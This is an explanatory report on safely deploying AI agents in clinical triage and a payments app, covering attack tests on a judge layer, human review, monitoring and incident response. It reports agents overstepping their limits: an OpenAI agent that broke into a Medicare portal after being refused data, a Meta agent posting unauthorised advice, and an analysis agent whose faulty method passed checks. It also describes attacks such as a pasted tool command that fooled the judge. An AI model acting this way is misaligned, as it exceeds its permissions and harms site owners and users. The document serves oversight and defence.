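| FinVault's safety instructions only | 41 of 107 | 44 of 107 |
| GPT-4o checks every step | 19 of 107 | 39 of 107 |
| FinHarness | 16 of 107 | 42 of 107 |
| FinHarness, with GPT-4o as the only judge | 9 of 107 | 40 of 107 |
| InferAct, another safety system, adapted for the test | 1 of 107 | 9 of 107 |

FinHarness cut the number of successful attacks by 25, and the agent approved only two fewer legitimate tasks with it. That difference of two could easily be chance, but if it is real, the same rate in example B would block about 45,000 of a million monthly tasks. The larger problem is that the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate tasks even without FinHarness. A bank couldn't use an agent like that, so the test doesn't show how many legitimate tasks FinHarness would block with a competent agent.

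The standard version of FinHarness also did little better than having GPT-4o check every step, and the difference of three attacks was not statistically significant. Its main advantage is that it calls GPT-4o, the stronger model, less often. Across the 214 cases, FinHarness made 685 calls to a judge, but only 138 went to GPT-4o, compared with 646 when GPT-4o was the only judge. Jia and colleagues didn't record the full cost, so a company would have to measure that itself, along with any delay for customers.

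When GPT-4o checked each step after the agent had carried it out, 38% of attacks succeeded, the same share as with no judge. Checking each step beforehand reduced this to 18%. A warning that comes after a transfer has gone through can influence the agent's next step but can't reverse the transfer.

FinHarness did worse on some simple attacks. In a separate set of 856 attacks, 24 gave the agent a direct malicious instruction. FinHarness let six of these succeed, compared with two when GPT-4o-mini checked every step. In one successful attack, the attacker pasted in a complete tool command and said it would correct a data-entry error, and GPT-4o accepted the explanation. Jia and colleagues suggest adding a fixed rule that rejects pasted commands before any model reads them.

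These results come from one small, old model, with one run per case and attackers who didn't know how FinHarness worked. An attacker who knew the scoring could try to stay below the threshold. A better model might help more than the extra layer. Of FinVault's 856 attacks, 20% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with FinHarness, while Yang and colleagues reported 7% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 without it. The two teams may have scored the attacks differently, but a bank should compare models before it spends much on a judge.

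### Gates for the two examples

A judge like the one in FinHarness can supplement the fixed gates below but shouldn't replace any of them. The numbers are starting points for the two invented services, and each deployer would have to adjust them after a silent trial.

| Gate | Example A: clinic triage | Example B: app with linked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The current patient's diagnoses, medicines and allergies, but no billing details | The current customer's balances and payments, but no full account numbers |
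| Expiry | Access ends when staff close the message | The connection ends after 90 days without use, and the app deletes its copies |
| Ways to send data out | The clinic's triage form only | No email or web tools in tasks that read bank records |
| Fixed limits | The model can't lower a level set by a red-flag rule | $500 per transfer, $1,000 a month per customer and $3 million a day across all customers |
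| Funds and payees | Not applicable | A separate account for the agent, with no borrowing, and payees the customer has approved |
| Missing or unclear information | A nurse calls within half an hour | The agent asks the customer and changes nothing |
| Threshold or confirmation | Hospital above 9%, a nurse's call between 2% and 9% | The customer confirms the exact amount and account for anything above the transfer cap, and every cancellation |
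| Time to correct a mistake | A maximum wait for every open message | A 24-hour delay on transfers, with a notice directly from the app |
| Actions the agent can never take | Closing a message or discharging a patient | Adding a payee, raising a cap or turning off a notice |

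## Human review before an output takes effect

Several of the gates for the clinic and the app rely on a person, such as the nurse who phones a patient or the customer who confirms a payment. California's privacy rules and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on a person. The estimate of 22 serious harms a year in example A is also based on the assumption that a later check catches 60% of the emergencies the agent misses.

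### One miss in 570 labels

Suppose a nurse has to approve every label below "emergency" before it takes effect. On a typical day, the agent sends 150 of its 1,000 contacts to emergency care and 850 elsewhere, and 1.5 of those 850 are emergencies. About one in 570 of the cases reviewed is therefore a missed emergency. At three minutes each, the 850 cases take 42.5 hours a day, or about seven hours of reviewing for each of six nurses.

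Each nurse checks about 140 labels a shift and encounters one that misses an emergency roughly once every four shifts. A nurse who approved every label without reading it would do no harm on most shifts, so neither she nor her manager would quickly find out that her review was useless.

The work could still be worthwhile. If the nurses catch 60% of the misses, they prevent about 33 serious harms a year, and each takes roughly 470 hours of nursing to prevent. If they catch 20%, each takes about 1,400 hours, and the clinic might do more good by having the same nurses phone patients.

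### How often people catch a model's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when your own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured it in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer to each, with its sources, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing the model's answers.

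The paper's counts imply that physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, or 34%. All 31 were among the 48 cases where the physician was right at first; none of the 44 cases where the physician was also wrong at first ended with the right answer. The 34% is a better figure for a clinic than the 65% (31 of 48) that seems to support the 60% assumption, because a nurse is unlikely to catch an emergency that she wouldn't have recognised by herself. With a 34% catch rate, the yearly number of serious harms in example A would be 36 instead of 22.

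Physicians kept their correct answer far more often when they thought none of the model's sources supported its wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23).

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment that found even lower rates. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 46%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was correct.

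Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The scores average all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably larger.

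People under time pressure may make bigger mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

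Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than in the clinic's queue. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was wrong in one case in eight, and the trial in Pakistan put errors into half of the recommendations for one group. A nurse who has just read 500 good labels has less reason to be suspicious, so she may catch fewer errors than the physicians did.

Some evidence from real care is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who did and didn't receive a chatbot's interview with the patient. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's conclusions. But this comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

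Review can also work well when the reviewer already knows what the output should say. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note of her own consultation remembers the patient, but the clinic's nurse has never spoken to the man whose label she is approving.

A clinic that hasn't measured its own reviewers' catch rate should therefore treat 60% as optimistic. Serious harms would range from 19 a year at a 65% catch rate to 44 a year at 20%.

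### Confirming a payment

These studies tested clinicians, so their percentages don't apply directly to people who approve payments, but the problem of rare errors does. Example B assumes ten tasks a month and one error in 1,000 tasks. A customer who had to confirm every task would see a mistake about once in eight years, and she would probably start tapping "yes" without reading long before then.

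She has one advantage over the nurse: she knows what she wanted, so she can spot a wrong amount without any expertise. She is much less likely to catch a mistaken request to cancel "HLM Direct", because she may not recognise the name of her home insurer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The confirmation screen should therefore show her what she needs to judge the request, such as that she has paid this company every month for three years and that cancelling could end an insurance policy.

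An adviser who approves trades for clients at a bank like UBS has a harder task, closer to the nurse's. The adviser can check on a screen that the amount is right, but also has to judge whether the trade suits the client, which takes longer.

### What a reviewer needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop achieves little by itself. That person has to understand what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in before it does damage. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to step in but neglect helping people understand the agent and see its work, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

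The main example comes from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass, and the team found the fault only when they looked at how the agent had produced it. A triage agent could likewise give a patient the right label for a bad reason, and a nurse who checked only the label would not know whether the agent's reasoning would work for the next patient.

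Checking the agent's full record is rarely practical, though. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour, ten times as long as the clinic's nurse has for each case.

They ask three things of deployers:

- Secure the right to see logs and commission an independent review after a failure, and define in advance what counts as an incident.
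- Name the people who can stop the agent, revoke its access or contest its output, and give them the time, training and expertise to do so.
- Organise oversight at the level of teams and the whole organisation, as well as the individual user.

Without these, they warn, a reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. A nurse who has to approve 300 labels an hour fits that description.

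The laboratory had no patients or customers, and Passi and Singh did not measure whether their recommendations reduce errors. Their fieldwork is good evidence of how a plausible output can hide a faulty process, but it gives no rate that a clinic or bank could use.

The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems contain similar duties. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

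- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A clinic could therefore meet the staffing duty with well-trained nurses without knowing whether they catch errors.

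A human signature may not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data-protection law either. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to lend.

### When the agent checks the clinician

Alternatively, a clinician can make the decision while an AI system flags possible mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the record, the tool checks it in the background and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal and has to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing, but still makes every decision.

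*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had it, rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

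During the first month, the officers who saw the warnings left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then coached the officers, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and told each officer how often they left a red warning unresolved. After that, officers left red warnings unresolved substantially less often.

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinical officers had the tool. It assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. "Failure" included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency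 care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial found no clear benefit to patients, but it was designed to detect a halving of failures and could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Physicians did rate the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool. Unlike the main period of the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

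The experts in Agweyu and colleagues' study also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or fully safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered only 284 of these responses justified. The main problem was that officers made too little use of good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the experts rated 42 of the warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a manager who rewards staff for clearing every red warning may teach them to follow those too.

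This evidence is limited for triage because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so it can't show whether the tool would catch a missed stroke. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda free computing and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the trial.

In example A, the same arrangement would have nurses triage all 1,000 contacts, and the agent would issue a warning only when it rated a patient as an emergency and the nurse didn't. That would produce at most 150 warnings a day, compared with 850 labels in the other arrangement. The clinic would miss fewer emergencies but save no labour, because at ten minutes a contact the nurses would still spend 167 hours a day on triage.

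Neither arrangement would catch an emergency that both the nurses and the agent miss. In the invented silent trial, nurses missed 15 of 300 emergencies and the agent missed nine, including six that the nurses also missed. If nurses acted on two-thirds of the agent's warnings, their misses would fall from 15 to nine. If they reviewed the agent's labels instead, they might at best reduce its misses from nine to six.

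### Designing the review

A nurse who rates the patient before seeing the agent's label forms her own view of the case, but she may still abandon it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, but they gave up 17 of those right answers after seeing the model's. The clinic's software should therefore save the nurse's first rating and use either that or the agent's, whichever is more urgent. Anyone who wants to lower the rating afterwards should need a second clinician's agreement. In the study, a rule that preserved the physicians' right first answers could have raised the share of the model's errors that they caught from 34% to 52%.

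It is less clear whether the order matters for diagnosis in general. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In either order, physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

The reviewer also needs the patient's own words because omissions, such as a blood thinner missing from a summary, are especially hard to find, as *For the record* notes. The screen should show the original messages beside the summary and list any red-flag questions the agent didn't ask. The agent's reasons should come last, because apparent support for a wrong answer strongly swayed the physicians.

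A clinic can measure its reviewers' vigilance with planted test cases, much as airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose that each day the clinic adds ten invented emergencies, labeled as less urgent than they are, to its 850 cases. Reviewing them takes half an hour a day, and after 30 days the clinic has 300 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. Each of the six nurses has only 50 results, so the clinic shouldn't use them to rank individuals. The nurses should know that test cases exist, and the software has to remove each one before it reaches the schedule.

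The test cases also make errors more common, so a nurse now sees about one error per 75 cases instead of one per 570. This may keep her more alert, in which case the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate at a clinic that stopped planting cases.

A nurse's authority matters most when she disagrees with the agent's label. She should be able to raise a patient's urgency with one click and no written justification. An emergency label should take effect immediately, because a patient with chest pain shouldn't have to wait for approval. The clinic must also plan for nights, when a label that needs approval could sit unread until morning. If it can't staff the review, it could use the agent only during opening hours and direct people to a telephone line at other times.

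Reviewing fewer cases more carefully may catch more errors. Suppose the 100 labels the agent is least sure of include one of the day's 1.5 misses. If nurses spent ten minutes on each of these labels and caught 70% of the misses among them, they would catch 0.7 a day in about 17 hours of work. Checking all 850 labels for three minutes each, with a 34% catch rate, would catch only 0.5 a day and take 42.5 hours.

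Other models can help to choose those cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case that was based on three language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the trial can't show which cue helped. A green light could give false reassurance, since the models in Srirag and colleagues' triage study tended to make the same mistakes.

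A clinic also cannot rely on the agent's uncertainty alone to select conversations for review. The agent that never asked how suddenly a woman's headache began may still be confident that she can wait. Nurses should also review conversations where a red-flag question went unanswered or where the patient, such as a baby, could get worse quickly.

In financial uses, reversibility is often a better guide than uncertainty to which outputs need human review. A bank can often recover an ordinary debit to a familiar payee, so its reviewers can let that go through and spend their time on wires, instant payments and insurance cancellations.

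## Monitoring, stopping and repairing harm after release

Some errors will get past the tests, the gates and the reviewers. The harm they do then depends largely on how long they go undetected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and 84 days passed before anyone who could repair the site knew about it.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament, describes how an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. After another agency's site refused it non-public data, the agent found a way to make the Medicare site's server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

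| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |
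| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The same delay could have done much more harm if the agent had reached those records.

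Very little of the delay was technical. OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but its staff didn't find the breach for 54 days, until they reviewed billions of old runs. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the Australians. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The warning sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Once staff saw it, they needed four days to confirm the flaw and close the portal.

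Kwon accepted at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it.

Kwon said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

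If an update doubled the miss rate in example A and nobody noticed for 84 days, the agent would miss 126 extra emergencies, and about five more patients would suffer serious harm. The clinic's contract with its supplier should therefore name a person to phone about a fault and set a deadline for making the call.

### What to record

To work out why a patient got the wrong label, the clinic needs a record of:

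- the patient's messages and the parts of the medical record the agent read
- the version of the model and the instructions it was running with
- every tool call and its result
- the label, any change a nurse made to it, and the time of each
- what happened to the patient afterwards

Many agents won't record all of this unless someone sets them up to do so. Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are ready-made software for connecting a model to tools and memory. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records organisations need to monitor agents. There was also no settled common format for these records, and OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes work to define one. During the silent trial, a clinic can check whether its records are complete enough by trying to reconstruct ten finished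 cases from them alone.

Ordinary software logs are a poor way to monitor an agent, because they mostly show whether a request went through, and a transfer to the wrong person can go through without an error. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that an agent's failure may surface long after its cause, for example when an outdated note read at step 3 leads to a mistake at step 18. If an agent wrongly remembers that a patient has no heart disease, the log has to show when the agent stored that note and each time it used it.

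The cause can also lie outside the agent's use of its tools. In March 2026, an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed its flawed advice and, for about two hours, exposed large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Mann first reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Meta confirmed it but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled".

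A log of that agent's actions would show a forum post and nothing alarming. Meta would also have needed a record of who opened the data and why. Similarly, a bank that gives its staff an advisory agent should record which staff decisions followed the agent's advice.

Several agents working together are even harder to monitor. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviewed monitoring tools and found that only 14% could even partly monitor what passes between agents. A clinic that uses one agent to ask questions and another to score the answers may have to keep its own record of what the first passes to the second.

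Keeping complete logs is expensive, and the logs contain the same private information as the medical or bank records they describe. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping more for high-stakes uses and deciding in advance who may read the logs and for how long. They also describe how Anthropic cut the extra computation for one safety check from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what looked risky. The app in example B could do this with its million monthly tasks. It should also examine a random sample of the tasks that the light check doesn't flag, because that check will miss kinds of failure that nobody thought of.

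### What to watch

Complaints are the easiest warning to collect, but often the slowest to arrive. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports that 52% of the engineers and developers it surveyed discovered problems through customer complaints. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Complaints are an especially bad guide in triage because a patient who dies at home can't complain.

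Some changes show up well before anyone is hurt. The agent in example A normally sends 150 of its 1,000 daily contacts to emergency care. With a steady mix of patients, chance alone would produce a day with 120 or fewer less than once in 200 days. The mix varies, with more injuries at weekends and more chest infections in winter, so the clinic should compare each day with similar days. A low count is a good reason for a nurse to read some of that day's conversations, though it doesn't prove that the agent is missing emergencies. The clinic should also count how often nurses raise a label and how many red-flag questions go unanswered.

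The app in example B delays transfers by 24 hours, so cancellations can reveal a problem quickly. If customers cancel half of the 1,000 mistaken transfers a month, that is about 17 cancellations a day, plus some from people who changed their minds. If 60 customers cancel transfers one morning, something has probably gone wrong, and most of the money is still in their accounts.

Someone has to be responsible for monitoring these numbers. In a survey by Splunk, another seller of monitoring software, 38% of IT and engineering staff said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for monitoring AI (Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026)). In a clinic, that person should be a clinician who can stop the agent without asking the team that built it.

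### A stopping rule

One event is enough to stop an agent if the gates should have made it impossible. Examples are a reply that contains another customer's balance, a payment to a payee the customer never approved, or a triage label less urgent than a red-flag rule requires. The clinic can't treat missed emergencies this way, because when it released the agent it accepted that some would occur. It needs a threshold for when the number of misses is too high to put down to chance and suggests that the agent is performing worse than expected.

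The agent in example A misses 1.5 emergencies a day, or 45 in 30 days. Suppose the clinic hears about one in five of these, from a hospital or a relative. It should then expect nine reports in 30 days. The actual number will vary, and if the misses are independent, the chance of exactly *k* reports when the clinic expects *λ* is:

**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!**

If an update doubles the miss rate, the clinic should expect 18 reports instead of nine. Adding up the probabilities of every count at or above the alarm level gives the chance of an alarm, shown below.

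| Reports in 30 days that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 95% |
| 15 | 4% | 79% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 53% |

An alarm at 15 is a reasonable compromise. If the clinic counts in separate 30-day periods, it will have a false alarm about once every two years. But by the end of the first period, the worse agent has missed 45 extra emergencies. Under example A's assumptions, later checks fail to catch 18 of those in time, and about two patients come to serious harm. The chance that the alarm still hasn't gone off by then is 21%.

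The clinic could add up the last 30 days every morning instead of waiting for the period to end. It would often catch a bad update sooner, but it would have more false alarms, because each morning's total could exceed the alarm threshold by chance.

The alarm is also reliable only if the rate of reporting stays steady. If the local hospital starts telling the clinic about one miss in three, the expected count rises from nine to 15 even though the agent hasn't changed. An alarm should therefore trigger a response that is quick and easy to reverse, such as returning to the previous version, while clinicians find out what happened.

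### Hearing about misses sooner

Better reporting improves this rule more than a better threshold would. If the clinic heard about four in five misses, it would reach the same expected counts, nine reported misses for the usual agent and 18 for the worse one, in seven and a half days. By then, the worse agent would have missed about 11 extra emergencies instead of 45.

The day after triage, the clinic could send an automatic message to all 850 patients a day whom the agent rates below "emergency", asking whether they got worse or went to hospital, and have nurses phone those who say yes. Phoning a random tenth of the patients instead would find only about a tenth of the misses, and phoning all of them for three minutes each would take 42.5 hours of calls a day. The sickest patients are the least likely to answer the message, so the clinic also needs data on admissions and deaths from local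 hospitals, as it did in the silent trial.

In a staged release, the clinic gives a new version to a small share of patients first. If one patient in ten gets it, a doubled miss rate causes 4.5 extra misses in 30 days instead of 45. But reports also arrive ten times more slowly. With one miss in five reported, the clinic would expect 1.8 reports from this group instead of 0.9, a difference too small to be good evidence that the miss rate has doubled. An equally good test would take 300 days, and by then the new version would have missed the same 45 extra emergencies.

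Staging works much better against large faults. Suppose the update raises the miss rate from 5% to 50%, and the clinic learns of four out of every five misses. If a tenth of the patients receive the update, the clinic would expect 3.6 reports from them in three days instead of 0.36. An alarm set at three reports would catch the fault in that time about 70% of the time, with a 0.6% chance of a false alarm. The update would have caused about four extra misses, compared with 40 if every patient had received it. For smaller faults, the clinic has to rely mainly on retesting each new version on saved messages before release.

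### Turning the agent off

Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anything unusual, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. Automatic halting suits the app in example B, because a faulty agent could make thousands of payments before anyone read an alert. If the monitoring halts the agent by mistake, some customers pay a bill late.

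To stop an agent, the deployer should cancel its access keys. Telling the model to stop isn't reliable, since other copies may be halfway through a task. The app company should also freeze transfers that are still within the 24-hour delay, and save the agent's records and memory before anyone resets it. If the fault is a leak, the agent must lose its read-only access too.

In Monte Carlo's survey, 36% of respondents said they could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. 62% of leaders said their organisation had automated rollbacks or kill switches, compared with 52% of builders. A deployer can check its own controls by switching the agent off during a quiet period and timing how long it takes.

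Stopping the agent suddenly can itself hurt patients. Without it, triage in example A would take 167 hours of nursing a day, or 24 nurses working seven hours each. The clinic has six nurses reviewing labels. If it can't call in another 18, it needs a fallback that six can manage. After a bad update, the best fallback is usually the previous version, which the clinic should keep ready to run. If that version is also unsafe, the clinic can keep asking the red-flag questions, which don't need the model. The nurses can then phone everyone who answers yes to one, and the clinic can direct other patients to a telephone line.

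### Finding and helping the people affected

Suppose the clinic discovers that an update doubled the miss rate for 30 days. In that time, the agent rated about 25,500 contacts below "emergency". About 36 of them were emergencies that no later check caught in time, and the clinic doesn't know which ones.

Nurses can't phone 25,500 people in a day, so the clinic has to decide whom to call first. It can run the previous version on the saved messages and look for patients whom that version rates as more urgent. If that is 4% of them, nurses have 1,020 people to phone, including 68 who contacted the clinic in the last two days. They should call those 68 first, because some may still be ill at home. The 68 calls would take about 11 hours in total, so six nurses could finish in two hours. The clinic should send everyone else a message that lists the danger signs and gives a number to call. Staff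 should check for deaths before sending it, so that bereaved families don't receive a message meant for the patient.

Each call should begin with what the patient needs to do now. The clinic also owes an injured patient an honest account of what happened, prompt treatment, a corrected record and a way to claim compensation. In England, the law requires care providers to tell patients about serious harm and apologise. Nurses shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish before calling. OpenAI gave waiting for an investigation to finish as its reason for 29 days of silence.

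When the harm is financial, the company should refund customers before it tries to recover the money from the recipients, and it should start with customers who are about to miss rent. Refunding only the transfer may not be enough, because a customer may also have paid overdraft or late fees. Some people won't know they have a claim. If a lender learns after a year that its agent misread the freelance translator's income, it should repay her the $480 she overpaid and lower her rate for the remaining four years.

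Finding the people affected by a breach can take months if nobody knows whose information the database holds. A breach at Serviceaide, a company that sells AI agents, exposed records of 483,126 patients of Catholic Health, a hospital group in Buffalo, New York. According to Serviceaide's notice, a database was "inadvertently made publicly available" from 19 September to 5 November 2024. HIPAA Journal reports that anyone could open it without logging in. Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November and hired a firm to work out whose information was in the database. Its notice to patients is dated 5 May 2025, nearly six months later. The company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out.

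The Serviceaide breach belongs in a count of health-data breaches, but neither the press report nor the notice justifies counting it as harm by an AI agent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* has a title that suggests an agent failed, but the article says only that Serviceaide is an "agentic AI company", and the notice's explanation of the exposure doesn't mention an agent.

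### Reporting duties

The deployer may also have to tell the authorities. These are the main duties in the EU and the US:

| Event | Who reports | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a medical device, EU | Manufacturer, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | May 2021 |
| Death or serious injury linked to a medical device, US | Manufacturer, to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if it must act to prevent a serious danger to the public | 1996 |
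| The same, in a US hospital or outpatient treatment centre | The facility, to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA for a death | 10 working days | 1996 |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system, EU | Provider, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| Breach of personal data, EU | The organisation responsible, to the data-protection authority, and to the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people | May 2018 |
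| Breach of health records, US | Healthcare provider or insurer, to patients, and to the government at the same time if it affects 500 or more | 60 days | 2009 |
| Breach affecting 500 or more customers of a non-bank financial company, US | The company, to the Federal Trade Commission | 30 days | May 2024 |
| Computer incident that seriously disrupts a bank, US | The bank, to its federal regulator | 36 hours | May 2022 |
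| Major IT incident at a financial firm, EU | The firm, to its regulator | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | January 2025 |

Health apps that fall outside the US rules for healthcare providers must also notify the Federal Trade Commission and their users of a breach within 60 days. US states have their own laws on notifying customers, some with shorter deadlines.

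The clinic in example A might have several of these duties after one death. If its agent is a medical device, the manufacturer has to report the death, and in the US the clinic may have to as well, although doctors' offices are exempt. US manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so a heart attack that the agent missed but a nurse caught in time can still count. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. For AI that is a medical device, the Act leaves the reporting of injuries to device law and requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

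A mistaken transfer fits none of these rows unless a data breach or a serious IT failure caused it. The app in example B could send $400,000 a month to the wrong people, and these rules would not require its operator to tell a regulator, though the operator's contracts or licence might.

Most of these deadlines begin when the organisation learns of the incident, so they do little about an organisation that doesn't look for incidents. The US health-records rule partly closes this gap by counting from the day reasonable diligence would have revealed the breach. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome that. OpenAI's security team took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and the company then kept it to itself for another 29. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut those 29 days to three, but it wouldn't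 have shortened the first 54 days.
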